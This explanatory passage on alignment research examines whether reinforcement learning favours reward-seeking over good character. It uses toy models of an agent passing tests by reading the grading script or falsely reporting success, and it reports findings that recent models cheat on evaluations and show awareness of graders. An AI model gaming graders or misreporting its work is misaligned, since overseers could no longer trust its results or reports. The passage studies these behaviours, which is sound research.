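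Suppose a coding agent solves a task properly in 20% of its attempts, passes by reading the grading script in 2%, and fails in the other 78%. If success by either route earns one point, the average reward is 0.22, and each success earns 0.78 more than that. The push towards proper solutions is then 0.2 × 0.78, or 0.156, and the push towards reading the script is 0.02 × 0.78, or 0.0156. The two behaviours earn the same reward, but proper solutions gain ten times as fast because they started out ten times as common.

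Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics as a reason to pay attention to a model's alignment before heavy RL begins. On this view, a modest amount of early alignment training could influence which behaviour a much larger RL run strengthens. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Jagadeesh and colleagues cite, provides some experimental support. Training on documents that explained the reasons for good conduct improved alignment more than training on examples of good conduct alone, and some of the benefit survived later RL. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, however, documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference in most realistic tests after RL.

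Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help researchers compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that RL on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

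If a thousand kinds of task share one RL run, a trick that helps with only one of them gets about a thousandth of the training. Working out how the grader assigns scores can help with all of them, so every kind of task can reinforce it.

In the toy model behind this hypothesis, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which means that the variety needed, D, follows a power law in the starting probability p:

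D ≈ c · p^(−a).

If a were 0.5, for instance, reward-seeking that was a hundred times rarer at the start would need ten times as much variety. This is only a hypothesis about real models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives RL might favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

Honesty can also help across many tasks, provided the grader rewards it. Suppose an agent can't finish a job. If it admits this, it gets a mark of h. If it falsely reports success, it gets 1 when the grader believes it and 0 when the grader catches the lie, which happens with probability q. Honesty earns more on average when

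h > 1 − q.

With pass-or-fail marks, an honest report earns nothing (h = 0), so lying earns more on average unless the grader catches every lie. If an honest report earns half a mark, honesty earns more once the grader catches more than half of the lies. A longer RL run with the same marks would further reinforce whichever behaviour earns more.

RL could therefore make good character persist in one run and replace it with score-seeking in another. OpenAI's trait training rewarded admissions of uncertainty and failure, whereas the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied trained capabilities. But the good results of trait training don't prove that it produced good character, because a model that had learned that graders prefer careful medical answers might also keep giving them when a prompt told it to be careless.

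The coding results count somewhat against that interpretation. The health-only model cheated less on impossible problems, where cheating was the only way to pass the visible tests. A model that pursued only test scores should have kept cheating, though a more sophisticated one might have detected the check for cheating. Højmark and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that alignment training extends less well to new situations when a model is more aware of its graders.

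Researchers could use the same method to settle much of this. They would give two copies of the trait-trained model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty, and do the same with two copies of the model that had only standard RL. If trait training made honesty depend less on the grader, the trait-trained copies should differ less in honesty than the other pair.

### Evidence from released models

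Recent models have generally received much more RL than older ones, and their behavior gives some support to both views. On the trait tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues built, scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although openness to correction and transparency about their own reasoning remained relative weaknesses. But Højmark and colleagues report that the independent evaluator METR detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. They also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of the grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

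None of this isolates the effect of RL, because developers can also change the base model, the safety data and the graders between releases, and a more capable model may find more ways to cheat. To separate these causes, outsiders would need versions of the same model saved at different points in its RL run, which the companies with the most capable models seldom publish.
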